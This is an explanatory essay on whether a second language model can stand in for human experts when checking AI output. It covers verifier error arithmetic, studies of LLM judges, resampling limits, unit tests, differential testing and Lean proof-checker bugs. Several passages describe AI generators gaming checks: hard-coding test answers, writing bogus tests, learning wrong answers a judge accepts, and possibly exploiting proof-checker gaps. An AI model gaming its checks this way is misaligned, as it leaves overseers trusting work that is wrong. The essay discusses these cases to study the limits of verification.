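# Whether a Second AI Model Can Replace a Human Expert in Checking AI Output

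## The argument for letting one model check another

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now produce code, reports, proofs and medical advice faster than qualified people can read them. A common response is to have a second model check the first one's output. The first model is the *generator*, and the second, which judges whether the output is correct or good, is the *verifier*. Papers often call the verifier an "LLM-as-a-judge". The *ground truth* is whether the output really is correct. Establishing it takes something other than a model's opinion, such as running the program or waiting for the biopsy result.

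The shortage of reviewers is easiest to see at software companies, because they record who reviewed what. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI tools. The volume of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human review also became thinner, with written comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, but this is only mild evidence that the new arrangement works. As He and colleagues point out, many defects never lead to a reversal, and the reversal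 rate is a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain.

Security research has the same backlog. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed.

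The software engineering researcher Martin Monperrus argues that review only works when reviewer and producer operate at similar speed, so people checking machine-speed output must eventually fail. If he is right, either the reviewer must also be a machine, the output must slow down, or much of it will go out unread. This is a reason to want a machine reviewer, but the case for replacing human experts also needs premises to show that one would work.

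### The four premises

Advocates seldom write the argument out in full. It goes roughly like this:

1. Checking an output is easier than producing it, so a model can reliably check work that it, or a model like it, could not reliably produce.
2. There is a standard to check against: a correct answer, a specification, a set of criteria that competent people accept.
3. The verifier's errors differ from the generator's, so that the verifier catches a good part of what the generator gets wrong.
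4. The verifier agrees with experts at a high rate, and this shows that it can replace them.

The first three premises explain why a verifier should work, while the fourth concerns measured agreement. In practice, people rely mostly on the fourth. They measure agreement on a few hundred cases, find it high, and don't examine the other three. Agreement alone isn't good enough evidence, because a verifier can have a high agreement rate and still miss most errors, as the arithmetic below shows. The third premise fails when the two models have correlated errors, meaning that they are wrong on the same items more often than you would expect from their separate error rates.

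An *executable check* is a test, a reference program or a proof checker that a machine runs and that returns pass or fail. Huyen gives an example in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*: if a model writes a function to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the function returns anything but 5 for 15 and 20, the function is wrong. Such a check makes the third premise unnecessary, because the generator's misconceptions don't affect the interpreter that runs the test. The fourth premise is also unnecessary, because nobody needs to measure how often the interpreter agrees with experts. The argument then depends more on the second premise. A function can pass the test for 15 and 20 and fail on other numbers, and a test suite is only as good as its match to what people wanted. If a model wrote the tests, they may also reflect the same errors as the function.

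### What it means to replace an expert

An expert who reviews a piece of work supplies the standard (what counts as a serious flaw, or an adequate treatment plan), applies it to the case, notices when it doesn't fit, and is accountable for the decision afterwards. Nearly all studies of verifiers are about applying the standard. So "the model can replace the expert" can mean at least three things, some much more demanding than others.

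The weakest claim is that the verifier gives the same average score as a human expert. A company choosing between two generators needs to know which is better overall, so wrong verdicts matter less if they cancel out or a statistician can correct for them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the verifiers individually accepted most of the bad feedback. But with human labels for five of the generators, they could model each verifier's leniency and estimate a generator's overall accuracy to within 1.2 percentage points.

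A stronger meaning is that the model and the expert reach the same verdict on each case. Anyone who acts on outputs one at a time needs this, such as someone merging a code change or sending an answer to a patient. If that patient gets a wrong answer, an opposite error on another case doesn't correct it.

The strongest reason to keep a human expert is the expert's ability to set or correct the standard itself. Anthropic's security work illustrates this fairly clearly. *Project Glasswing*, its May 2026 update, reports that reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, examined 1,752 flaws that its model had rated as high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6% were real, but confirmed only 62.4% as that severe. Reviewers can check whether a flaw exists by trying to reproduce it, but severity is partly a judgement, and the experts disagreed with the model about it far more often. Earlier,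 contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings in about 89% of 198 cases. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected at the time that the public had no figure for how often the model flagged sound code. The two severity figures count different things, so the gap between them isn't a measured decline, but the early one was plainly weak grounds for trusting the ratings.

The software's maintainers sometimes mark a real flaw as "won't fix", for instance because the project doesn't undertake to defend against that kind of attack. In doing so, they set the standard. A verifier could learn to predict these decisions well enough to match the maintainers case by case. But if the maintainers changed their policy, the verifier would be the one in error, so the maintainers would still be setting the standard.

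Responsibility for the decision is even harder to hand to a model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that when results take years to show, a firm that hires an expert is paying mainly for someone to carry the risk of being responsible for the outcome, and only a little for the time spent inspecting. A model can't carry that risk, but the company that deploys it can, and Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to compete by selling insured outcomes. On that view, responsibility would move from the individual expert to a firm with the assets to cover losses, though the firm would still need some way to know what it was insuring.

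### Measuring a verifier

Most of the evidence is about replacement in the case-by-case sense, which takes two numbers to describe. The *true acceptance rate* is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the *true rejection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. (Papers call them the true positive rate and the true negative rate.) Both are needed because a verifier that accepts everything has a perfect true acceptance rate but is useless.

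What a user cares about is neither of these directly, but how many of the accepted outputs are still wrong. That depends on the generator too. If the generator is right with probability $g$, and the verifier has true acceptance rate $a$ and true rejection rate $r$, then the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-g)(1-r)}{g\,a + (1-g)(1-r)}$$

Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of its right answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones. Now suppose a better generator comes along, right 95% of the time, whose mistakes are harder to spot, so that the verifier rejects only 30% of them. For 10,000 answers in each case:

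| | Generator right 80% of the time | Generator right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 7,600 | 9,025 |
| Right answers rejected | 400 | 475 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 1,400 | 150 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 600 | 350 |
| Error rate before checking | 20% | 5% |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Verdicts that match the ground truth | 90.0% | 91.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.22 |

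In the first case the verifier is worth using, because it cuts the error rate from 20% to 7.3%, though it also rejects 400 correct answers. In the second case it cuts the error rate only from 5% to 3.7%. It also rejects 475 correct answers while catching 150 wrong ones, so about three quarters of the answers it rejects are correct.

Notice that the share of verdicts matching the ground truth goes *up* slightly between the two cases, while the verifier gets much worse at its job. Right answers are so common in the second case that almost any verifier will agree with the truth most of the time. *Cohen's kappa* is a standard correction for this. It measures agreement beyond what chance would give:

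$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters gave verdicts at random, each at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In the second case, 95% of the answers are right and the verifier accepts 93.75% of all answers. Random verdicts at those rates would match 89.4% of the time, so the actual 91.8% is only slightly better than chance. A verifier that accepted every answer would have a raw agreement of 95%, higher than both verifiers in the table, but a kappa of 0.

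The second case pairs a better generator with a lower true rejection rate because a stronger model's errors can be harder to detect. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on problems with known answers. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak generator (Llama-3.1-8B), but only 17% of those from a much stronger one (Qwen3-32B). Strong generators make fewer obvious mistakes, and their wrong solutions tend to be internally consistent.

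The student-program study produced similar figures. About 7.5% of the human-labeled feedback was wrong. Most of the 14 verifiers accepted more than 96% of the good feedback, and most rejected less than 25% of the bad. If those two limits were the actual rates, checking would reduce the error rate from 7.5% to about 6%, and raw agreement with the human labels would be about 91%. The strictest verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 53.5% of the bad feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the good, the lowest share of any model in the study. The verifiers date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would very likely do better on the same student programs. It is less clear that they would do better on the output of current generators, because the generators have improved too.

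### GPT-4 as a judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for the practice. Others had already used models as judges, but had not systematically studied how well it worked. Zheng and colleagues wanted to rank chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post, which have no single correct answer. They had six models answer 80 two-part questions, and asked GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading model) and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better.

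Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Two judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them. Correcting for chance at those rates, as kappa does, gives 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.62 for the humans without ties, and about 0.49 and 0.45 with them. GPT-4 therefore agreed with humans slightly more often than they agreed with each other, with or without ties, but the often-quoted 85% covers only the clearer cases, 859 of 1,343 votes. Agreement also rose with the gap in performance between the two chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. The average win rates GPT-4 gave each chatbot closely tracked the human ones. GPT-4 can thus replace human judges in the weakest sense, which is the relevant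 one for ranking chatbots.

This setting is more favorable to verifiers than most because Zheng and colleagues were measuring what people prefer, which made people's votes the standard. A doctor's diagnosis is not a standard in the same way, because the doctor can be wrong about the disease. High agreement on chatbot preferences therefore doesn't show that a verifier would be reliable on tasks where it and the experts might make the same mistake.

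Zheng and colleagues also reported most of the weaknesses that later work has studied. When they swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model only 23.8%. Padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list fooled GPT-4 in 8.7% of cases and the other two judges in 91.3%. GPT-4 and Claude both seemed to favour their own answers, although the data were too limited to be sure. The mathematics result is probably the hardest to reconcile with the first premise. In 14 of 20 trials, GPT-4 was misled into accepting a wrong answer to a mathematics question, including on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem alone first and then showed it that solution while it graded, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

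Newer judges have reduced some of these problems but not eliminated them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on a benchmark of paired answers. When the two answers swapped places, the weakest judge changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7%.

Opinion on the practice remains split. Huyen recommends testing directly whether the output does its job wherever such a test exists, and using an AI judge, while watching for its biases, where it is the only automatic option. Maja Trębacz, in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, presents code review as a practical way to make people's ability to verify code grow as fast as machines' ability to write it. Catalini and colleagues are sceptical, calling AI checking AI a "tempting shortcut" that makes the verified share of work look stable while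 its real reliability falls, because an inexpensive check lets more tasks count as "verified" whether or not it catches anything. Their conclusion depends on the checker and the doer failing in the same places, which is an input to their model.

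## Whether checking is easier than producing

For some tasks, checking is plainly easier than producing. In *RSA-896*, the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis (2026) published the two prime factors of the 270-digit number RSA-896, found with Claude's help on 19 September 2026. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years. Checking the result takes one multiplication of two 135-digit numbers, which a laptop finishes in far less than a second. You can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

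Checking a proposed factorization takes little work and very little skill. Someone who knows nothing about factoring can do it, and the result doesn't depend on whether Claude is trustworthy. Checks that take little work often take little skill too, but the case for a second model depends mainly on how little skill is needed. A verifier that has to be as capable as the generator might still save money, but it can't reliably check work that it couldn't have produced.

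A sudoku is similar. Solving one means trying out many candidates, while checking a filled grid only means looking for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The puzzle is one of the examples that the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gave in 2025 for "asymmetry of verification", the idea that for some tasks it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. Wei names five properties that make a task verifiable:

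- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- a machine can check many solutions at the same time;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality closely;
- the check can rank solutions, and not only pass or fail them.

Wei proposed the "verifier's law" to predict what AI will learn to do. It holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI on it. If so, models will improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, and the work that still needs an expert will increasingly be hard to check. The list also shows how much the first premise depends on the second, because people need a standard both to agree on what counts as good and to design a check that tracks it.

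In computer science, the formal version of this question is P versus NP, which is roughly whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions also has a quick way to find them. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But given a list of 300 names, you only have to look up 44,850 pairs. Fortnow firmly believes that some quickly checkable problems have no quick way to find solutions, but the question is still open. Even a proof wouldn't settle the practical question, since as Fortnow notes, existing software might still work well on the cases people care about.

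In the Facebook example, nobody knows a short, general way to check the claim that *no* such group of 300 exists. Experts often have to approve claims of this kind, such as that a program has no security hole. The same problem affects Wei's observation that Instagram took engineers years to build but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. A layperson can tell whether photos load, but not whether the site leaks private messages. Confirming a leak that someone has already found is much easier than ruling out every leak, which is a reason to have verifiers look for specific errors instead of certifying that there are none.

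Alignment researchers also disagree about how generally checking is easier than producing. The best guess in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* is that its author and the researcher Paul Christiano see AI so differently because Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally easy.

### Where the advantage disappears

Wei says that checking isn't always easier than producing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them yourself. Following someone else's data-processing code closely enough to be sure of it can take as long as writing your own. Many data analyses have the same problem, because a reviewer may have to rerun the whole analysis from the raw data to confirm that the analyst dropped the right rows and joined the right tables.

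For other tasks, checking is harder than producing. A model can write a factual essay in seconds, but a fact-checker has to look up every claim in it. Wei's more extreme example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. A diagnosis can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the doctor misheard a heart murmur, the written record contains the mistake, and a reviewer who reads only the record will see a diagnosis that fits it. To catch the error, someone has to examine the patient again.

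A human reviewer also has to look up the claims, rerun the analysis and see the patient, which is part of why reviewers are in short supply. Where checking takes as much work as producing, human review can't keep up with machine output. Demand for a machine verifier is therefore likely to be strongest on the tasks where the first premise, that checking is easier than producing, is weakest.

People can sometimes make checking easier than producing by doing work in advance. Wei points out that an answer key makes it trivial to check a competition problem, and that a good set of test cases does the same for code. Preparation isn't always enough. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps, but someone would still have to look up an obscure name. Where preparation is enough, a person or some other trusted source has already done the hard part, so the verifier's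 success is no evidence that it could have checked the answer without that help.

Facts are hard to check without access to sources. If a model doesn't know when a minor politician was born, thinking longer about a proposed date won't help much. Experimental results are mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that an earlier experiment with Qwen-2 models found no advantage for verification on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, and that other researchers have documented tasks on which models generate better than they verify. The paper attributes the Natural Questions result to widely covered facts and considers the tasks on which models generate better to be a different class, so it doesn't conclude that verification has no advantage for facts.

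### Models checking problems they cannot solve

The theoretical case that checking is easier than producing is much stronger for reasoning. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a solution as a path through a network, where each node is a stage of the argument and each link is a valid inference. The generator has to find a path from the premises to the conclusion, while the verifier only has to check the links on one proposed path. If there are ten possible moves at every stage and the argument takes 20 steps, a blind search has $10^{20}$ possible paths to explore, but the verifier has only 20 links to check.

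Checking an argument step by step works only if the verifier is very reliable on each step. A verifier that wrongly objects to 1% of valid steps, independently each time, will reject about 18% of sound 20-step arguments. It also has to check the steps, but Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the answers instead. A verifier that works this way loses most of the theoretical advantage of checking.

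Their study is the most thorough test of the premise so far. The 15 models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in college-level knowledge, and 901 in logical and scientific reasoning. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models. The verifiers then saw problems with proposed solutions, but no reference answers. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct solutions they accepted and the share of incorrect solutions they rejected. A coin flip would score 0.5.

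On easier problems, the verifiers accepted more of the correct answers. Their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. The habit of solving and comparing explains much of this. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob picks from six balls, two of which share a colour, and either of those two will do, so the answer is 1/3. A small model got this right, but GPT-4o worked out its own answer of 1/5 and rejected the correct one. On the hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this sort in its own solution. (Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, did the counting, so this figure itself relies on a model judge.)

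The true rejection rate depended much more on which model had produced the answer. The fall from 68% to 17% described earlier was for one verifier, but nearly all verifiers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger generators, in all three subject areas. Problem difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because Zhou and colleagues compared generators on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B was asked for the probability that two numbers drawn from the first six primes have an even sum. It correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, then counted that case as even and concluded that an even sum was certain. The verifier caught the contradiction. The examples suggest that a strong generator is more likely to overlook a case early on, which leaves no contradiction to find.

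The verifier's own ability mattered too, but how much depended on the problem:

- On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were better verifiers, almost in a straight line (the correlation was above 0.9).
- On hard problems, extra ability bought very little. Balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 0.65. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, and both scored about 0.7 as verifiers.
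- On the easiest problems, being able to solve them wasn't enough. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their scores as verifiers differed by about 0.1.

On hard logic problems, some verifiers did worse than a coin flip. This can happen when a verifier solves a multiple-choice question itself and accepts only answers that match its own. Suppose there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct answer. When the generator is also wrong, the two pick the same option about half the time, so the verifier accepts about half of the wrong answers. Its true acceptance rate is 0 and its true rejection rate is about 0.5, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

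These results count against the strong form of the premise. The argument for a second model needs verifiers to be reliable on problems that they can't reliably solve, and on those problems they scored about 0.65 or 0.7 at best. However, a capable model can save effort by checking instead of solving, at least on problems that it can mostly solve. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o alone was right 95.2% of the time, and the small model Qwen3-4B alone 93.8%. When GPT-4o filtered Qwen3-4B's answers, accuracy was 95.4%, and GPT-4o produced only 193 tokens (word fragments) per prompt, compared with 482 when it solved the problems itself.

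All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would solve most of the same problems outright. Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the study with two Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, and with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. The main patterns held, though the reasoning models got better at rejecting wrong answers as problems became easier. Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat with 2026 models. The specific rates are surely out of date, but the relationships are more likely to have survived, because "hard" here means hard for the models involved, and people most want a check on problems at the edge of what current models can do.

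### Choosing among many attempts

Developers often use a verifier to choose among outputs. The generator produces outputs until one passes, or it produces many and the verifier picks the best. If checking were easy, this would let a weak generator match a strong one, given enough attempts.

But more attempts also give wrong answers more chances to pass. If the generator keeps trying one problem until the verifier accepts an answer, the formula in the previous section still gives the chance that the accepted answer is wrong, with $g$ as the generator's success rate on that problem. This chance doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so more attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts an answer, but not that the accepted answer is right.

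Across a mix of problems, it gets worse. Take 1,000 easy problems, on which each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, and 1,000 hard ones, on which it succeeds 1% of the time. Let the verifier accept every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, which is far better than most of the model verifiers above. The last column counts a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1:

| Attempts allowed | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | No answer | Right minus wrong |
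|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 119 | 1,071 | 691 |
| 2 | 963 | 211 | 826 | 752 |
| 3 | 997 | 290 | 713 | 707 |
| 50 | 1,067 | 930 | 3 | 137 |

Allowing 50 attempts instead of 2 adds 104 right answers and 719 wrong ones. Answers to easy problems pass almost immediately, so nearly all the later attempts go to hard problems, where about nine in ten of the answers that pass are wrong. Without the extra attempts, the user would have been told there was no answer, which is usually better than getting a wrong one.

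Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same thing with real programs. They had models write solutions to short programming tasks, accepted those that passed the tasks' original tests, and ran the accepted solutions through a much larger set of hidden tests. Accepted solutions from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, and the failure rate rose nearly linearly as model ability fell. Several weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers assigned a penalty to each faulty program, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. When that penalty exceeded the benefit of a correct program, the best number was sometimes zero. The models are now outdated, but the limit on what repeated attempts can achieve follows from arithmetic and applies to any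 verifier that sometimes accepts wrong output.

This can hold even though a weak generator's errors are typically easier to detect, because it makes many more of them and more can get through in total. Zhou and colleagues report a case where filtering by GPT-4o shrank the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, but that case used fairly easy problems. Over whole subject areas, filtering mostly closed between 30% and 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

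Later work has looked at verifiers that give a score instead of a pass or fail. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated picking the highest-scoring of many attempts when the score has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. With 4,096 attempts, this method gave 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect verifier would give. If quality follows a bell curve, a perfect verifier would give the same improvement with about 18 attempts, so an imperfect score can waste nearly all of the extra attempts.

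Even this is optimistic, because in the simulation the verifier's errors are random noise. A generator that trains against a verifier can learn which wrong answers the verifier accepts. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which optimising against a fixed learned judge kept raising the judge's score while the true quality rose at first and then fell. The paper therefore sets three requirements for a good verifier: its acceptances track the truth, checking takes far less work than generating, and a generator can't learn to produce wrong answers that it accepts. According to the paper, only proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games now meet all three. The programming results above suggest that program execution doesn't always meet them, since running a program against too few tests also lets wrong solutions through. A proof checker doesn't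 let invalid proofs through, and if it rejects a valid one, for instance because it runs out of time, the generator can try again.

### The tasks for which the premise holds

Whether checking is easier than producing depends mostly on where the information needed for the check is. For a factorisation, a filled sudoku or a timetable that must satisfy a list of constraints, the problem and the output contain all of that information, so a weak verifier is enough, however capable the generator is.

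The solution to a mathematics problem, or a logical argument in ordinary prose, in principle contains everything needed to check it, but the verifier must have the skill to do so. For current models, this seems to be roughly the skill needed to solve the problem. If so, checking takes less work than producing when the problem is well within the verifier's ability, but this gives little reason to trust the verifier on harder problems.

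Much of the information needed to check a factual essay or a diagnosis is outside the text, in an archive or in the patient. A more capable verifier helps only if it can get that information, and then it has to do much of the work that a human checker would.

Many real outputs mix all of these. In a report on a clinical trial, a simple program can check that the percentages add up, and a model with access to a database can confirm that the cited papers exist. Neither check tests whether the trial measured the right outcome.

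## Checking against tests, reference implementations and formal proofs

A second model can most plausibly replace a human expert when an executable check settles whether the output is right, because the model then only has to build or run the check. Someone still has to write a correct *specification*, a statement of what the output is supposed to do. This takes difficult judgement, and people often underestimate how hard it is.

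*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small programming task as an example. The function takes a list of numbers and returns the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if the list never goes down. Positions start at 0, so for the list 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 the right answer is 3. The paper also gives a faulty version, which searches backwards from the end of the list but stops before comparing the second number with the first. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 it returns −1 instead of 1.

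### Unit tests

A unit test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should give. Someone chooses the input and works out the expected output, and then a machine runs the program and compares its output with the expected one. A second model can do the first two steps, which aren't mechanical, but it can get either one wrong.

Faulty programs can pass a test if its inputs are badly chosen. The list 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 looks like a reasonable test, but the faulty function passes it. The list also wouldn't expose a model's misreading of the task as asking for the *first* fall instead of the last, because it contains only one fall and both readings give the same answer. If the expected output is wrong, the test rejects correct programs and accepts any program that contains the same mistake.

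A generator that can see the tests can also pass them by hard-coding the answers. For example, it can write a function that returns 3 for the list 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 and −1 for everything else. If a developer trains a model by rewarding passed tests, this trick earns as much reward as a real solution. Hidden tests prevent the simplest version of it, because the generator can't hard-code answers to inputs it hasn't seen, but they don't help when the same coding agent writes both the program and its tests. The programmer William Martin lists "bogus tests" among the typical faults of AI-written code, and AI Beat (2026) describes patches whose new tests pass on the repaired code but wouldn't catch the bug if it came back.

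One defence is to have a machine run the tests on deliberately broken copies of the program, called mutants, and count how many the tests reject. This measures test quality without relying on a model's opinion, but it covers only the kinds of fault that a person or model thought to introduce.

### Reference implementations

A reference implementation is a program that people already trust, usually because it is simple or has worked for years. Someone checking a faster version, or one in another programming language, can give both programs the same inputs and compare the outputs. This is called *differential testing*. Nobody has to work out the expected outputs, so a machine can run millions of comparisons. The second model only has to write the code that generates inputs. Poorly chosen inputs may miss bugs, but they won't make the expected outputs wrong.

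Suppose a bug affects a share $p$ of inputs and the tester draws $n$ inputs at random. The chance that the bug survives all the tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For a bug that affects 0.1% of inputs and 1,000 tests, this is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. The table gives the chance of survival for other cases:

| Share of inputs the bug affects | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
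| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

To have a 95% chance of catching a bug, the tester needs about $3/p$ tests, or 3,000 for the 0.1% bug. A computer can usually run that many in seconds, so bugs of this size are fairly easy to catch.

The harder problem is that $p$ depends on how the tester draws the inputs. If a list contains $n$ different numbers in random order, the faulty list function is wrong only when the list falls at the first step and rises at every later one, which has probability $(n-1)/n!$. For lists of seven numbers that is 1 in 840, and 1,000 random tests miss the bug about 30% of the time. For lists of ten it is 1 in 403,200, and 1,000 tests almost always miss it. For lists of two it is 1 in 2, so a tester who includes very short lists will find the bug quickly, while one who draws only long lists may never find it. Knowing where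 programs tend to fail can therefore help more than running a thousand times as many tests.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. The compiled version of a text-slicing function disagreed with the function's logical definition, but only at an extreme input. Comparing the two on random inputs has little chance of finding a bug like this, since trying every value of a single 64-bit number would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second. The company found it while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review method. The case shows that a model can add to mechanical checks by reading the code. Nobody had to rely on the model's judgment that the bug was real, because the company could demonstrate it.

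Differential testing needs a reference implementation, and a new feature usually doesn't have one. A second model could write a slow, simple version from the task description, but that version is also model output and may contain the same misreading of the task as the program under test. Even an old, trusted program can have bugs, and a new program that matches it exactly will reproduce them.

### Proof checkers

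A proof can cover every possible input, not just the one used in a test. To use Lean as a proof checker, a person or a model writes a statement in a formal language, followed by a proof detailed enough for a machine to check. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* then checks that every step follows from fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms of mathematics and the author's definitions and assumptions. This holds regardless of who found the proof or whether a second model rates it as convincing. For the list function, the statement would be that the function returns the right answer for every possible list, which can't be proved for the faulty version.

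This guarantee requires a kernel without bugs. Lean's kernel is small partly for this reason. Lean's developers (2026) also host independently written kernels, which allow differential testing, where a disagreement between two kernels can expose a bug.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the kernel skipped a check on an unusual kind of definition. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), a malicious program could use this gap to get any statement accepted. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of a second, unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed by then. The Lean team had a fix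 for the kernel ready an hour after the report.

Ordinary proofs are very unlikely to hit such a gap, since only code that bypasses Lean's usual front end could reach it. A model under strong pressure to get proofs accepted might find one, though, which would be the proof-checking version of gaming a test. De Moura advises using an independent checker and keeping both it and Lean up to date.

Even after developers fix a kernel's bugs, it cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which two lines of Lean prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The first line redefines the + symbol as multiplication, and the second states the theorem, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. Lean's official tools report no error and display the result as "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel has made no mistake, because the proof is valid for the redefined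 symbol.

An author might do this to deceive, but can also get a similar result by accident. When Dai and colleagues had a model write formal specifications for the list function, its most common wrong version allowed the answer −1 for every list. A program that always returns −1 meets that specification, so a proof checker would be right to certify that it does.

A specification can also be correct but cover too little. The blog kirancodes.me examined lean-zip, a file-compression library with Lean proofs that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The module that opens ZIP archives had no theorems. It read a size from an untrusted file and, without checking it, tried to reserve that much memory. There was also a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on and that the proofs assume is correct. The blog compares this with a 2011 study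 by Yang and colleagues, who tested C compilers with random programs. In CompCert, they found bugs in the front end, which had no proofs, but none in the optimisation stages that had been proved correct.

### Writing the specification

Most people who want software describe it in ordinary language, so someone has to translate the request into logic before a proof checker can be used. If a model does the translation, users again have to trust a model's opinion, now about what they wanted. Models have often translated such requests badly. Dai and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote contracts (conditions on a program's inputs and outputs) for short Python tasks. Among the contracts that raised no false alarms on a correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty variant.

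Asking the model for a specification many times and taking the most common meaning can still select a wrong one. Dai and colleagues drew 30 specifications for the list function from the model Qwen3.6-Flash. Five had the right meaning and eight had the wrong one that always allows −1, so a vote would select the wrong meaning.

Their own method has the model write the specification in two artificial formal languages, designed so that the model can't translate a formula from one to the other just by swapping symbols. A *solver*, a program that can prove logical formulas equivalent, then compares the two versions, and the method accepts the specification only if the solver proves they mean the same thing. This is meant to make the model work out the meaning separately each time, so that it is less likely to make the same mistake twice.

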